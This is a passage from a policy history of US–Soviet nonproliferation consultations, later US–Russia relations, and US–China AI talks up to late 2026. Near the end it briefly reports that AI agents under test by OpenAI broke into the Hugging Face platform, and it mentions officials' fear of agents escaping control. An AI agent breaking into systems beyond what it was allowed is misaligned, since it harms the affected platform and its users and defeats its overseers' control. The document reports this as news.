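The hardest subject was a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet delegate opened with a message from Gorbachev in favour of a ban, and most other governments wanted negotiations to resume. The United States and Britain insisted on deep cuts in arsenals first. Mexico threatened to put the matter to a vote, which the United States would probably have lost, and the Soviet Union told the neutral and non-aligned states that it would support the Mexican resolutions if consensus proved impossible. But Soviet delegates helped to write a compromise that avoided the vote. In the final text, the conference, "except for certain states", regretted that there was no test ban, and the text then gave those states' view that arms reductions should come first. The CIA called the disagreement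 the first open split between the United States and the Soviet Union over the NPT since the treaty entered into force.

William Epstein, writing in the bulletin of the Canadian group Science for Peace, thought Moscow wanted to avoid a vote because of its "policy of solidarity with the US" on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He credited Lewis Dunn and the Mexican ambassador, Alfonso García Robles, with negotiating the outcome.

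The *Final Declaration of the Third Review Conference of the NPT 1985* (1985) called the treaty "essential to international peace and security" and restated its aims. The members agreed for the first time that nobody had demonstrated the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, the label India had used for its 1974 nuclear test. They expressed concern about the Israeli and South African programmes but took no action. Switzerland, Belgium and West Germany accepted only a vague formula that leaned towards requiring full-scope safeguards of buyers. Delegates stayed up until 5 a.m. on the last night because Iran and Iraq, which were at war, could not agree on how to mention alleged Iraqi attacks on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor.

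*Fragile consensus on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed the consensus to a wish to avoid confrontation and found little enthusiasm for the treaty.

Moscow would have wanted the conference to succeed even without the consultations. It had long supported the NPT, and the CIA believed that Soviet and East European delegates were avoiding confrontation partly to protect the Reagan–Gorbachev summit planned for November. The neutral and non-aligned states were also less united than they had been in 1980. The talks probably added a specific promise about conduct, made early enough for both delegations to plan around it. American negotiators could argue about a test ban knowing that Moscow did not want to wreck the conference.

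Sceptics cannot easily dismiss this effect, but better relations between the two powers did not guarantee success. Only three of the six review conferences from 1975 to 2000 produced full declarations (Stoiber 2003, *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*). The members failed to agree on one in 1990, a few months after Bush and Gorbachev had issued a joint statement supporting the treaty.

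### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. Defenders of the talks would like to count this as a success. There is evidence of an American request and of Soviet pressure, but the two concerned different things.

The request came in 1983, the worst year for relations between the powers. Drawing on intelligence, the United States objected in a diplomatic note to nuclear assistance that the Soviets were about to give North Korea. The Soviets replied that they had not realised the assistance could help with weapons. They then withheld or changed enough of it to satisfy the United States, the Los Angeles Times reported.

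This is the clearest case from those years of a request followed by a change in Soviet behaviour. Washington was objecting to Soviet aid for a communist neighbour, which counts against the view that the two powers never asked each other for anything awkward. But the newspaper did not report what the assistance was or how much Moscow gave up. The consultations may have played no part, because governments usually deliver diplomatic notes through their embassies. Perhaps the talks made Moscow more willing to believe the note, or perhaps Kennedy followed it up at the second round, whose date we do not know.

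By March 1985 the Soviet Union was negotiating to build a nuclear power plant in North Korea. The Embassy of Hungary in North Korea (1985) reported that the two sides had almost reached a preliminary agreement, and that North Korea hoped the plant would bring it economic and political prestige. The North Korean premier, Kang Song San, agreed to the project in Moscow that December (Los Angeles Times, *North Korean Premier Signs Kremlin Accord*). The CIA's *North Korea-USSR* says that joining the NPT had probably been a condition of the Soviet help. It describes North Korea as a reluctant member that would not publicly acknowledge joining but badly needed energy.

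The CIA's view was a reasonable inference, but the sources cited here do not show that Washington asked Moscow to make North Korea join the NPT. Moscow also had its own reasons to require it. It had long favoured full-scope safeguards, which North Korea would have to accept as a member. Moscow had not imposed those safeguards on India, but North Korea was less able to refuse. Soviet policy and bargaining power are enough to explain why North Korea joined, although American concern may have strengthened Moscow's resolve.

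Accession also achieved less than it seemed to at the time. The treaty gives a state eighteen months from the start of negotiations to conclude its safeguards agreement, but North Korea's did not enter into force until April 1992. According to the CIA, South Korea felt more threatened after the accession because it feared that membership would give the North easier access to nuclear technology.

### Exports and inspections

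Shultz had also wanted to hear in the first round about Soviet plans to let the IAEA inspect some civilian facilities. In February 1985 the Soviet Union concluded an agreement with the agency covering 29 power reactors and four research reactors. This was more than American officials had expected, although the United States had put about 230 facilities on its own list. The first inspections, of one power reactor and one research reactor, took place a few days before the review conference.

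There is little reason to credit the consultations with this agreement, because Shultz's cable shows that Moscow had already made the offer before the first round. The CIA thought the Soviets had timed the inspections for maximum effect in Geneva. American experts had been through the same process and may have given useful advice, but Moscow's wish to look good at the conference better explains the timing.

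Shultz also wanted to discuss controls on dual-use goods. The main exporters did not agree on common rules for these until 1992, after inspectors learned how much industrial equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme. If American and Soviet officials reached an understanding in the 1980s, they did not persuade other exporters to adopt it.

The Zangger Committee's additions of 1984 and 1985 are a better candidate, but the two powers might well have supported them without meeting separately. Potter (2009) recalled that their export policies had already converged closely by 1985, under both Democratic and Republican presidents. The Soviet Union had also been cautious about nuclear exports long before the consultations. After China announced in 1958 that it would use Soviet aid to develop weapons, and the Sino-Soviet split followed, Moscow cut back its nuclear exports and broke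 promises to build large power plants in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

Agreement between Washington and Moscow on full-scope safeguards was not enough, because the Soviet Union could not change the policy of West Germany, an American ally.

### Complaints of collusion

Some of the states the two powers were trying to restrain resented this cooperation. The Los Angeles Times expected them to complain at the review conference that Washington and Moscow had worked together to keep nuclear weapons out of the Third World while failing to reduce their own arsenals. Non-nuclear states also protested that the money the nuclear powers had spent on preventing proliferation should have gone to civilian nuclear technology in poorer countries. In early 1985, Mexico, Sweden, Greece, India, Argentina and Tanzania met in New Delhi and strongly criticised the major powers' record on arms control.

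The resumption of arms talks that spring did not satisfy the critics. Sweden told the Conference on Disarmament, a multilateral negotiating body in Geneva, that "the mere existence of bilateral negotiations is not enough" to meet the obligation in Article VI. After the review conference, the CIA noted that some countries had viewed US–Soviet cooperation "less benignly" than its analysts did. The agency blacked out the next lines in the copy it released in 2019, so we do not know which countries it meant.

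Exceptions for friendly states made the complaints more convincing. CIA analysts expected critics to point out that Washington had extensive dealings with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the treaty, but discriminated against Libya, Iran and Iraq, which had joined. Washington had grounds for distrusting those three governments, but its policy weakened the argument that joining would give a country access to civilian nuclear technology.

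The sceptics have to explain why anyone resented cooperation that they say changed so little. They could answer that most of the anger concerned nuclear arsenals, export rules and double standards, which would have existed even if Kennedy had never met Petrosyants. The consultations probably added little to that anger. Meetings between two delegations that published no rules gave developing countries less to attack than a revived London group would have. This supports the sceptics' view that the talks lasted partly because they were inconspicuous.

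### Documents that could settle the dispute

To show that the talks changed policy, a historian would need evidence of a request made at one of the five rounds and of a later decision by the other government that responded to it. The historian would also need to know what that government had already planned, since it might have promised only what it intended to do anyway. The 1983 note about North Korea comes closest to this standard, but the evidence for it is a newspaper report. The note itself, the Soviet reply and the files of Petrosyants's committee would show what Washington asked for and what Moscow withheld. Minutes of the second round might show whether the delegates discussed the note.

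The most useful evidence on North Korea's accession would show that American officials made a request at the Moscow or Helsinki round and that the Soviets then set a new condition in the power plant negotiations. If Moscow had set the condition before any American official mentioned it, the consultations would deserve little credit. If, soon after a meeting with Kennedy, Moscow ordered fuel brought home from Tajura in Libya, that would count against the sceptics even if nobody carried out the order.

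Explaining why the talks survived would require other documents, namely papers from the autumn and winter of 1983–84 in which officials considered whether to go ahead with the Vienna round. If officials kept the round because cancelling a technical meeting would have impressed nobody, the sceptics are right about its survival. If someone proposed cancelling it and others objected that the United States would lose Soviet help with exports or the review conference, a common interest is the better explanation. An order in the delegations' instructions not to raise India and Pakistan, so that the meetings could continue, would be strong evidence that the talks survived because they asked little.

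## Which channels survived the chill and which were cut

Comparing the consultations with other US–Soviet channels of the same years also helps test the three explanations. The leaders and the quarrels were the same, so a difference in outcome probably comes from the channel itself. For example, if Washington cut other talks that were just as cheap and technical, those qualities alone cannot have saved the consultations.

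| Channel | What happened | Who stopped it, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation consultations | Five rounds from December 1982 to April 1985, and more until the late 1980s | Nobody |
| Intermediate-range missile talks | Stopped on 23 November 1983; resumed in March 1985 | Soviet Union: the arrival of new American missiles in Western Europe |
| Strategic arms talks | Ended a round on 8 December 1983 with no date for the next; resumed in March 1985 | Soviet Union: the same missiles had changed the strategic situation |
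| Test-ban talks (with Britain) | Last met in November 1980; Reagan decided in July 1982 not to resume them | United States: earlier testing treaties needed better verification first |
| Yearly naval reviews | On schedule until 1984; missed in 1985 | Soviet Union: no formal reason, but the Pentagon had just cut the social events |
| Hotline upgrade | Talks from August 1983; agreement on 17 July 1984 | Nobody |
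| Scientific exchanges | Reduced from January 1980; several agreements lapsed in 1982 | United States: Afghanistan, then Poland |
| Cultural exchanges | No general agreement from the end of 1979 to November 1985 | United States: Afghanistan, then the Korean airliner |
| Aeroflot flights to the United States | Stopped in January 1982; resumed in 1986 | United States: Poland |
| Grain sales | Partial embargo from January 1980 to April 1981; new long-term agreement in August 1983 | United States: Afghanistan |

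Washington mostly stopped exchanges, flights and sales, to punish Moscow for its conduct in Afghanistan and Poland. Moscow, by contrast, left the arms talks over the weapons being negotiated. Before that, in September 1983, Reagan had penalised Moscow for shooting down the airliner by ending a transport agreement and breaking off talks on cultural exchanges and new consulates, but he still sent his arms negotiators back to Geneva.

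The Soviet refusal was also narrow. While the arms talks were suspended, Moscow took part in two rounds of nonproliferation talks and concluded the hotline agreement. Gromyko also went to Washington in September 1984 and met Reagan and Shultz, as Press reported. When the arms talks resumed, the two sides argued about linkage between the groups on space weapons, strategic arms and medium-range missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Open 3-Way Arms Talks*, the Soviet delegates stressed the connections between the groups, while the Americans insisted that developments in one should not interfere with the others.

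### Cheap exchanges

Like the nonproliferation consultations, the scientific exchanges were technical, cost little and attracted little public attention, and many of the scientists had known each other for years. Washington let the agreements lapse anyway. Low cost and friendships between specialists were therefore not enough to protect a channel, and a government can easily give up talks that require little of it.

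The suspension condition helps explain why suspending these exchanges was a good sanction. Many American officials thought Soviet scientists learned more from the exchanges than Americans did, so the value to Washington, v(own), was small and the value to Moscow, v(other), was larger. Suspending Aeroflot's flights was similar, because Pan Am had stopped flying to Moscow in 1978 and no American airline had a route to lose in return.

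### The navies

The yearly naval reviews are the closest match to the consultations, and we know more about how officials decided whether to hold them. They came from the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, which set rules to stop the two fleets from harassing each other. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the agreement was negotiated quickly, in two nine-day sessions, because naval staffs kept the subject practical and away from political attention. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement also required each side to give notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, report incidents through naval attachés, and attend an annual meeting to review how the agreement was working.

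The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan nearly derailed the 1980 IncSea review, due to open in Moscow on 12 May. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft that April of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review. Pentagon civilians had already considered postponing it or moving it to Vienna because of the invasion, and a vice admiral asked them to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

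M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against it. If the Americans did not attend, he said, the Soviets could claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that it would have to be renegotiated. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so repeated violations were a reason to hold it. The delegation went to Moscow on time, but the Americans declined the more lavish entertainments. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept reminding their visitors that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

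The reviews of 1981 to 1983 were cordial but frugal. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. John Lehman, the navy secretary, who was defending his own service's talks, said after the 1983 review that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment once the Americans raised them. He also acknowledged an American concession, a change in how US fighters approached Soviet bombers.

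The channel then failed in 1985, as relations were improving. That March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, the Pentagon announced it would curtail or drop the social events at that year's review because Moscow had neither apologised nor compensated his family. The Soviets then cancelled the review, but both governments still called the talks important and agreed to look for another date. The newspaper's editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and reported that senior naval officers valued the meetings.

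The same quarrel did not disrupt other channels. Kennedy and Petrosyants met in Helsinki in April, weeks after the shooting. The killing also led to a new contact. NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks* reported that Shultz and Dobrynin had agreed that the two armies' commanders in Europe should meet to prevent further incidents. One likely reason for the difference is that the Pentagon controlled the arrangements for the naval review and had lost an officer, while the State Department ran the nonproliferation talks.

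This supports the view that institutions matter, but it is weaker evidence that friendship between professionals does. In 1980 the admirals were ready to delay the review, but a lawyer stopped them. Five years later, naval officers wanted the meetings, which their civilian superior put at risk.

### Low visibility, equal need and third parties

The consultations attracted little attention, both powers probably needed them, and they were mostly about other countries. These features might explain their survival better than low cost does.

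Low visibility may help explain why the naval reviews survived, and it partly explains the survival of the hotline talks. The hotline had linked the two capitals since 1963 and still used a teleprinter that ran at 66 words a minute. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the idea of adding high-speed facsimile came from a study of possible American initiatives, which led Reagan to propose it in May 1983. Talks began that August, a few weeks before the airliner disaster. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that the delegations "quietly resumed" them in July 1984. But Reagan announced the resulting agreement publicly, calling it "a modest but positive step" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1984).

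Grain sales are a stronger counterexample to the idea that a channel had to be quiet to survive. Few dealings with Moscow were better known to American voters, yet Reagan lifted Carter's embargo in April 1981, largely to help farmers, and his administration signed a new agreement in August 1983. It kept the agreement after a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner a week later. A quiet channel may be easier to keep, but Washington had already dropped scientific exchanges that few people were watching.

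A channel did not have to focus on third states to survive either, because the naval reviews, the hotline and grain had nothing to do with them. We cannot tell from these cases whether such a focus was enough for a channel to survive, because only the nonproliferation consultations were devoted to other countries. The nearest comparison is the test-ban talks, which Washington abandoned, since a ban would also have made it harder for new states to develop nuclear weapons.

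A better explanation is that channels survived when both governments needed them equally. A collision between warships could have dragged both powers into a war, and the Naval History and Heritage Command says that both navies recognised this. A hotline is useful to one government only if the other also answers it. The Soviet Union needed grain, and American farmers needed buyers. By contrast, Washington thought the flights and exchanges benefited Moscow more than the United States. In the test-ban talks, too, Moscow wanted a ban more than the Reagan administration did.

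However, the argument becomes circular if we infer that both sides needed a channel from the fact that it survived. The naval case avoids this problem because Cifrino set out what the United States would lose before anyone had decided whether to go. No comparable evidence is available for the consultations. The arms talks remain an exception, because they broke down even though both powers needed to avoid nuclear war.

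Unlike the channels that survived, the arms talks also had no agreed rule to appeal to. The delegations in Geneva were bargaining over missiles that one side was about to deploy. The naval officers had a rule and could discuss violations of it, just as the nuclear diplomats had discussed the heavy water sale of 1976. Existing promises protected some trade too. Carter's embargo spared the eight million tonnes of grain a year that the United States had promised under a 1975 agreement. The scientific agreements had expiry dates, so Washington could let them lapse without breaking its word.

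Kennedy and Petrosyants were discussing how to carry out rules that both governments had already accepted in the NPT and the trigger list. These commitments cannot fully explain the consultations, because the NPT did not require the two powers to hold bilateral meetings.

These conclusions rest on only about six separate decisions. The table has ten rows, but Moscow stopped both sets of missile talks over the same deployment, and Washington imposed several sanctions at once. With so few decisions, anyone who looks long enough can find some feature that separates the channels that survived from those that were cut. The comparison is therefore better for ruling out simple explanations than for proving a more complicated one.

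### Russia and the United States after 2014

Regular consultations between the United States and Russia on nonproliferation had ended by 2008, but the two governments were still working together on several problems in the field when Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

The chill ended the joint US–Russian programme to protect nuclear weapons and materials from theft, which ran from 1991 to 2014 according to a chapter by Matthew Bunn in the volume by Bidgood and Potter. Russia also stopped discussing with the United States how to discourage countries from leaving the NPT. Semenov, in *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation Under Trump Administration*, suggests this was partly because Russia's main partner on that subject had been Ukraine. Even so, both countries joined other states in submitting a paper on the subject to the 2015 review conference.

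That conference began badly. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and disregarding the 1994 Budapest memorandum, which gave Ukraine security assurances when it renounced nuclear weapons. The Russian delegates had not expected him to raise these disputes there, and they replied with complaints about missile defence and American nuclear weapons in Europe. Both sides then softened their language. They submitted a joint paper with Britain on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and some participants thought the Russians and Americans were working in harmony.

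The harmony ended when Russia put forward its own paper on the zone. According to Semenov, Russian diplomats said they were trying to break a deadlock and hoped Washington would reluctantly agree, but Potter thought they already knew it would not and did not want to share the blame for failure. The conference failed because the United States rejected the text on the zone, mainly out of concern for Israel. On either account, Moscow no longer helped Washington out of an awkward position as it had over the test ban in 1985.

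Semenov found that nonproliferation had lost its "privileged status" by the preparatory meetings of 2017 to 2019. The wider quarrel between the two governments changed the agenda in 2018, when the Americans raised the use of chemical weapons in Syria and in the English city of Salisbury. The Russian delegate, Vladimir Yermakov, asked "why raise it here, on the NPT platform?" The quarrel also kept some Russian delegates out the following year, when the United States denied them visas. The two governments still held similar views on export controls and North Korea, and both opposed a new treaty banning nuclear weapons.

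The naval channel remained insulated after Crimea and held up better than the nonproliferation channel, which had been the better protected of the two in 1985. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported that the two navies had held their review in Naples in June 2016 despite a series of close encounters. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), they met again in May 2021, having missed 2020 only because of the pandemic.

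### From Zaporizhzhia to the 2026 conference

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made nuclear safeguards an issue in the war, a problem the IAEA had not faced when Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and that August Russia blocked the review conference's final document because it referred to the plant.

The 2026 conference also ended without agreement, on 22 May in New York, the third failure in a row. The immediate dispute was between the United States and Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.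 The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward.

The drafters had already removed much that might have caused trouble. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes that the final version no longer mentioned North Korea's programme or called for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic arsenals.

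Russia publicly blamed the United States. Kommersant's *Обзор, да и только* quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry as saying that the most serious obstacle was the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and in February and March 2026, carried out on the invented pretext of protecting the nonproliferation regime. The ministry still called the treaty a cornerstone of international security. One Russian expert told the newspaper that Russia was better off with no document than with a politicised one. Vedomosti's *Почему США, Россия и другие не договорились на конференции по ядерному оружию* (2026) reports that American representatives blamed Iran, calling it a persistent violator of the treaty.

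A failed conference is a poor measure of relations between two members. The 1990 conference failed when Washington and Moscow were on good terms, and the 2026 one might have failed even if they had worked closely together. Their public accusations afterwards are more revealing, because both delegations had taken care to avoid such accusations in 1985. Khotcholava (2026) still saw divisions over all three parts of the treaty (disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses) in November 2026, in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*.

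By then New START had expired, on 5 February, and the two powers had no regular talks on their own arsenals. In June Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, noted American signals of interest but said that full talks would require Washington to change its policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). He repeated the condition to the state news agency in September (Sputnik, *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability*, 2026). This is explicit linkage, but Moscow has not stated it consistently. On 1 October President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was ready to return to talks and had received no answer to its proposals (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

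Ryabkov was speaking about arms control, so his remarks do not prove that nonproliferation contacts had ended. He mentioned occasional meetings between senior officials at international events and possible consultations among the five recognised nuclear powers. Other bilateral contacts had survived. Minval Politika's *Рябков пообещал новый раунд консультаций с США до конца года* reported continuing contacts over Ukraine and a recent round of talks on "irritants" in the relationship, with another round due by the end of the year.

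### Why a shared interest was no longer enough

Semenov believes that Russia and the United States both still want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but disagree about how, with Russia preferring diplomacy and the United States preferring pressure. He is harsh about American "arrogance" and thinks some American actions were meant to provoke Russia. His chapter draws on interviews with Russian officials and is more sympathetic to their side, but he also reports that contacts with Russians had become "toxic" in Washington, which hurt the working relationship whoever was to blame.

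Bidgood and Potter, both Americans, also put much of the blame on the first Trump administration. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. They argue that fewer negotiations meant less of the working-level contact that builds trust.

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* gives more weight to Russia's wartime needs. Russia had helped negotiate the Iran agreement and United Nations sanctions on North Korea. After 2022 it relied on weapons from Iran and North Korea, the two countries whose nuclear programmes Washington most wanted to restrain, and became unwilling to press them. According to the brief, US–Russian cooperation began to falter when the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, and nearly collapsed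 when Russia invaded Ukraine.

No single one of these causes fits the dates. The work on securing nuclear materials ended in 2014, four years before Washington left the Iran agreement and eight years before Russia needed Iranian weapons for its war. Yet Russia joined the Iran agreement the year after it seized Crimea. The United States and Russia could still cooperate on a third country's nuclear programme when both wanted a deal, even after they had stopped working together inside Russia.

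Washington may also have misjudged how much Russia needed arms control. In December 2019 Putin offered to extend New START without conditions. Semenov says some American officials took the offer as a sign that Russia needed arms control more than the United States did, and held out for further concessions. The two governments extended the treaty only after Joe Biden became president in 2021.

The larger change was that the two powers' main disputes came to involve nuclear nonproliferation itself. In 1983 a meeting on safeguards could avoid most of those disputes. After 2014 they increasingly concerned the assurances Ukraine had received for giving up nuclear weapons, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and American strikes on safeguarded facilities in Iran, so officials could no longer discuss the treaty without discussing each other's conduct. Pakistan's nuclear program and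 Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had caused similar trouble in the early 1980s, but neither power had attacked or occupied the facilities in question.

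## How US–China talks on AI have fared so far

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and their second about 28 months later, in September 2026. American and Soviet delegations met five times on nonproliferation in a span of the same length. Most of the progress on AI has come at meetings between the two presidents, and officials have done little work in between.

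| Date | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Agreement to start government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials below ministerial rank | Exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Shared statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Donald Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a dialogue, which Beijing confirmed afterwards |
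| 20 September 2026 | New York | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | First session of the new dialogue |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Dialogue endorsed; agreement to set up an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Spoken understandings that American officials described afterwards |
| 27 November 2026, as planned | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear whether it took place |

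### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the dialogue to Biden and Xi's summit south of San Francisco in November 2023. The White House said the two presidents had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. The Chinese government said the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. Neither side specified how often officials would meet or what they would discuss.

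The first round took six months to arrange. Two technology specialists led the American side in Geneva: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Chinese delegation included officials from several technology and planning agencies, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat responsible for the whole American relationship, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

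Both governments were polite about the talks afterwards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Washington described open lines of communication on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", and Beijing stressed carrying out what the presidents had agreed. During the talks, however, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, chiefly controls on advanced chips.

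A second round seemed likely that summer. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in late August 2024, the Chinese account of his talks listed plans for another AI dialogue and a video call between military commanders. The commanders spoke about two weeks later, but the AI officials did not meet again while Biden was president.

Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed on one substantive point in Lima that November. Both governments reported their agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, so the new element was China's agreement. Agreeing was easy, since neither government was proposing to let a machine launch missiles. The statement did not cover the use of AI in early warning or in the advice that reaches a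 president, where an AI error could do harm even with a human formally in charge. It also provided no way to check compliance.

The two governments also co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, the American one in March and the Chinese one in July. They could evidently agree on general principles without a second round of talks.

### The lapse and the revival

The dialogue lapsed when the American administration changed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue it. He recalled that the new administration's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem very interested. That attitude explains the lack of talks in 2025 better than the lack of talks in the second half of 2024, when Biden's officials still wanted to talk. Neither government announced that it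 had suspended the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a truce in their trade war. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI as one of several promising fields for cooperation. No AI talks followed that winter.

According to the same article, a new model changed Washington's mind. In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic presented Mythos, a system powerful enough to alarm officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, officials from the two governments quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel, and a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had in other fields.

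The visit produced little in writing about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opened with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Beijing then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described their shared worry as misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

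Preparations for the talks took the summer. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that the talks would take place in September under US Treasury Secretary Bessent. The exact dates, participants and agenda were still undecided.

### The September agreement

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, during the eighth round of the trade negotiations they led for their countries. They ranked several levels above the officials who had gone to Geneva, but neither specialised in AI.

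China's Commerce Ministry treated the session as part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first only under that mechanism, since the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva. Four days later, the ministry listed the AI agreement among the results of the trade round, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

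Bessent gave the fullest account of their discussion. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent hoped to develop protocols that would give both governments the same understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state groups, especially in cyberspace. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also mentioned biological weapons.

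The two sides had a recent incident to discuss. In July, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents, and said the laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked.

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York session. The White House published its results on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, so readers can compare them almost word for word.

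| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

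The most visible difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name they use for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House uses this to mean AI in general, but researchers usually use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so a literal reader might think that the American text covers only those. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text kept the old one. When journalists asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's choice of term, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

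The other differences matter less. The Commerce Ministry's "before the end of November" fits both texts, although "by November" could also mean before the month began. The White House could call the dialogue established because Bessent and He had already met. The two texts match in substance, and neither defines an incident, names the offices that would send and receive warnings, or requires anyone to report.

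Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* describes the mechanism that negotiators discussed in New York as one for major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security, which suggests that they had a high threshold in mind. If so, the governments still had to decide who would judge whether an incident met it, and how quickly. A company may know about a runaway agent days before its government does. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

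Trump and Xi also spoke about AI quite differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had to keep AI under human control. The day after the summit ended, Trump said he did not want to integrate American AI development with China's and meant to keep the American lead.

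In the same week, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the memorandum separately from the eight outcomes, one of which was the AI dialogue. A military emergency caused by an AI system might therefore fall under either arrangement.

### Shenzhen and the next exchange

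On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group, that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in the next stage (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected them to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology and to set up a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents. This agenda was more technical than the one in the September texts.

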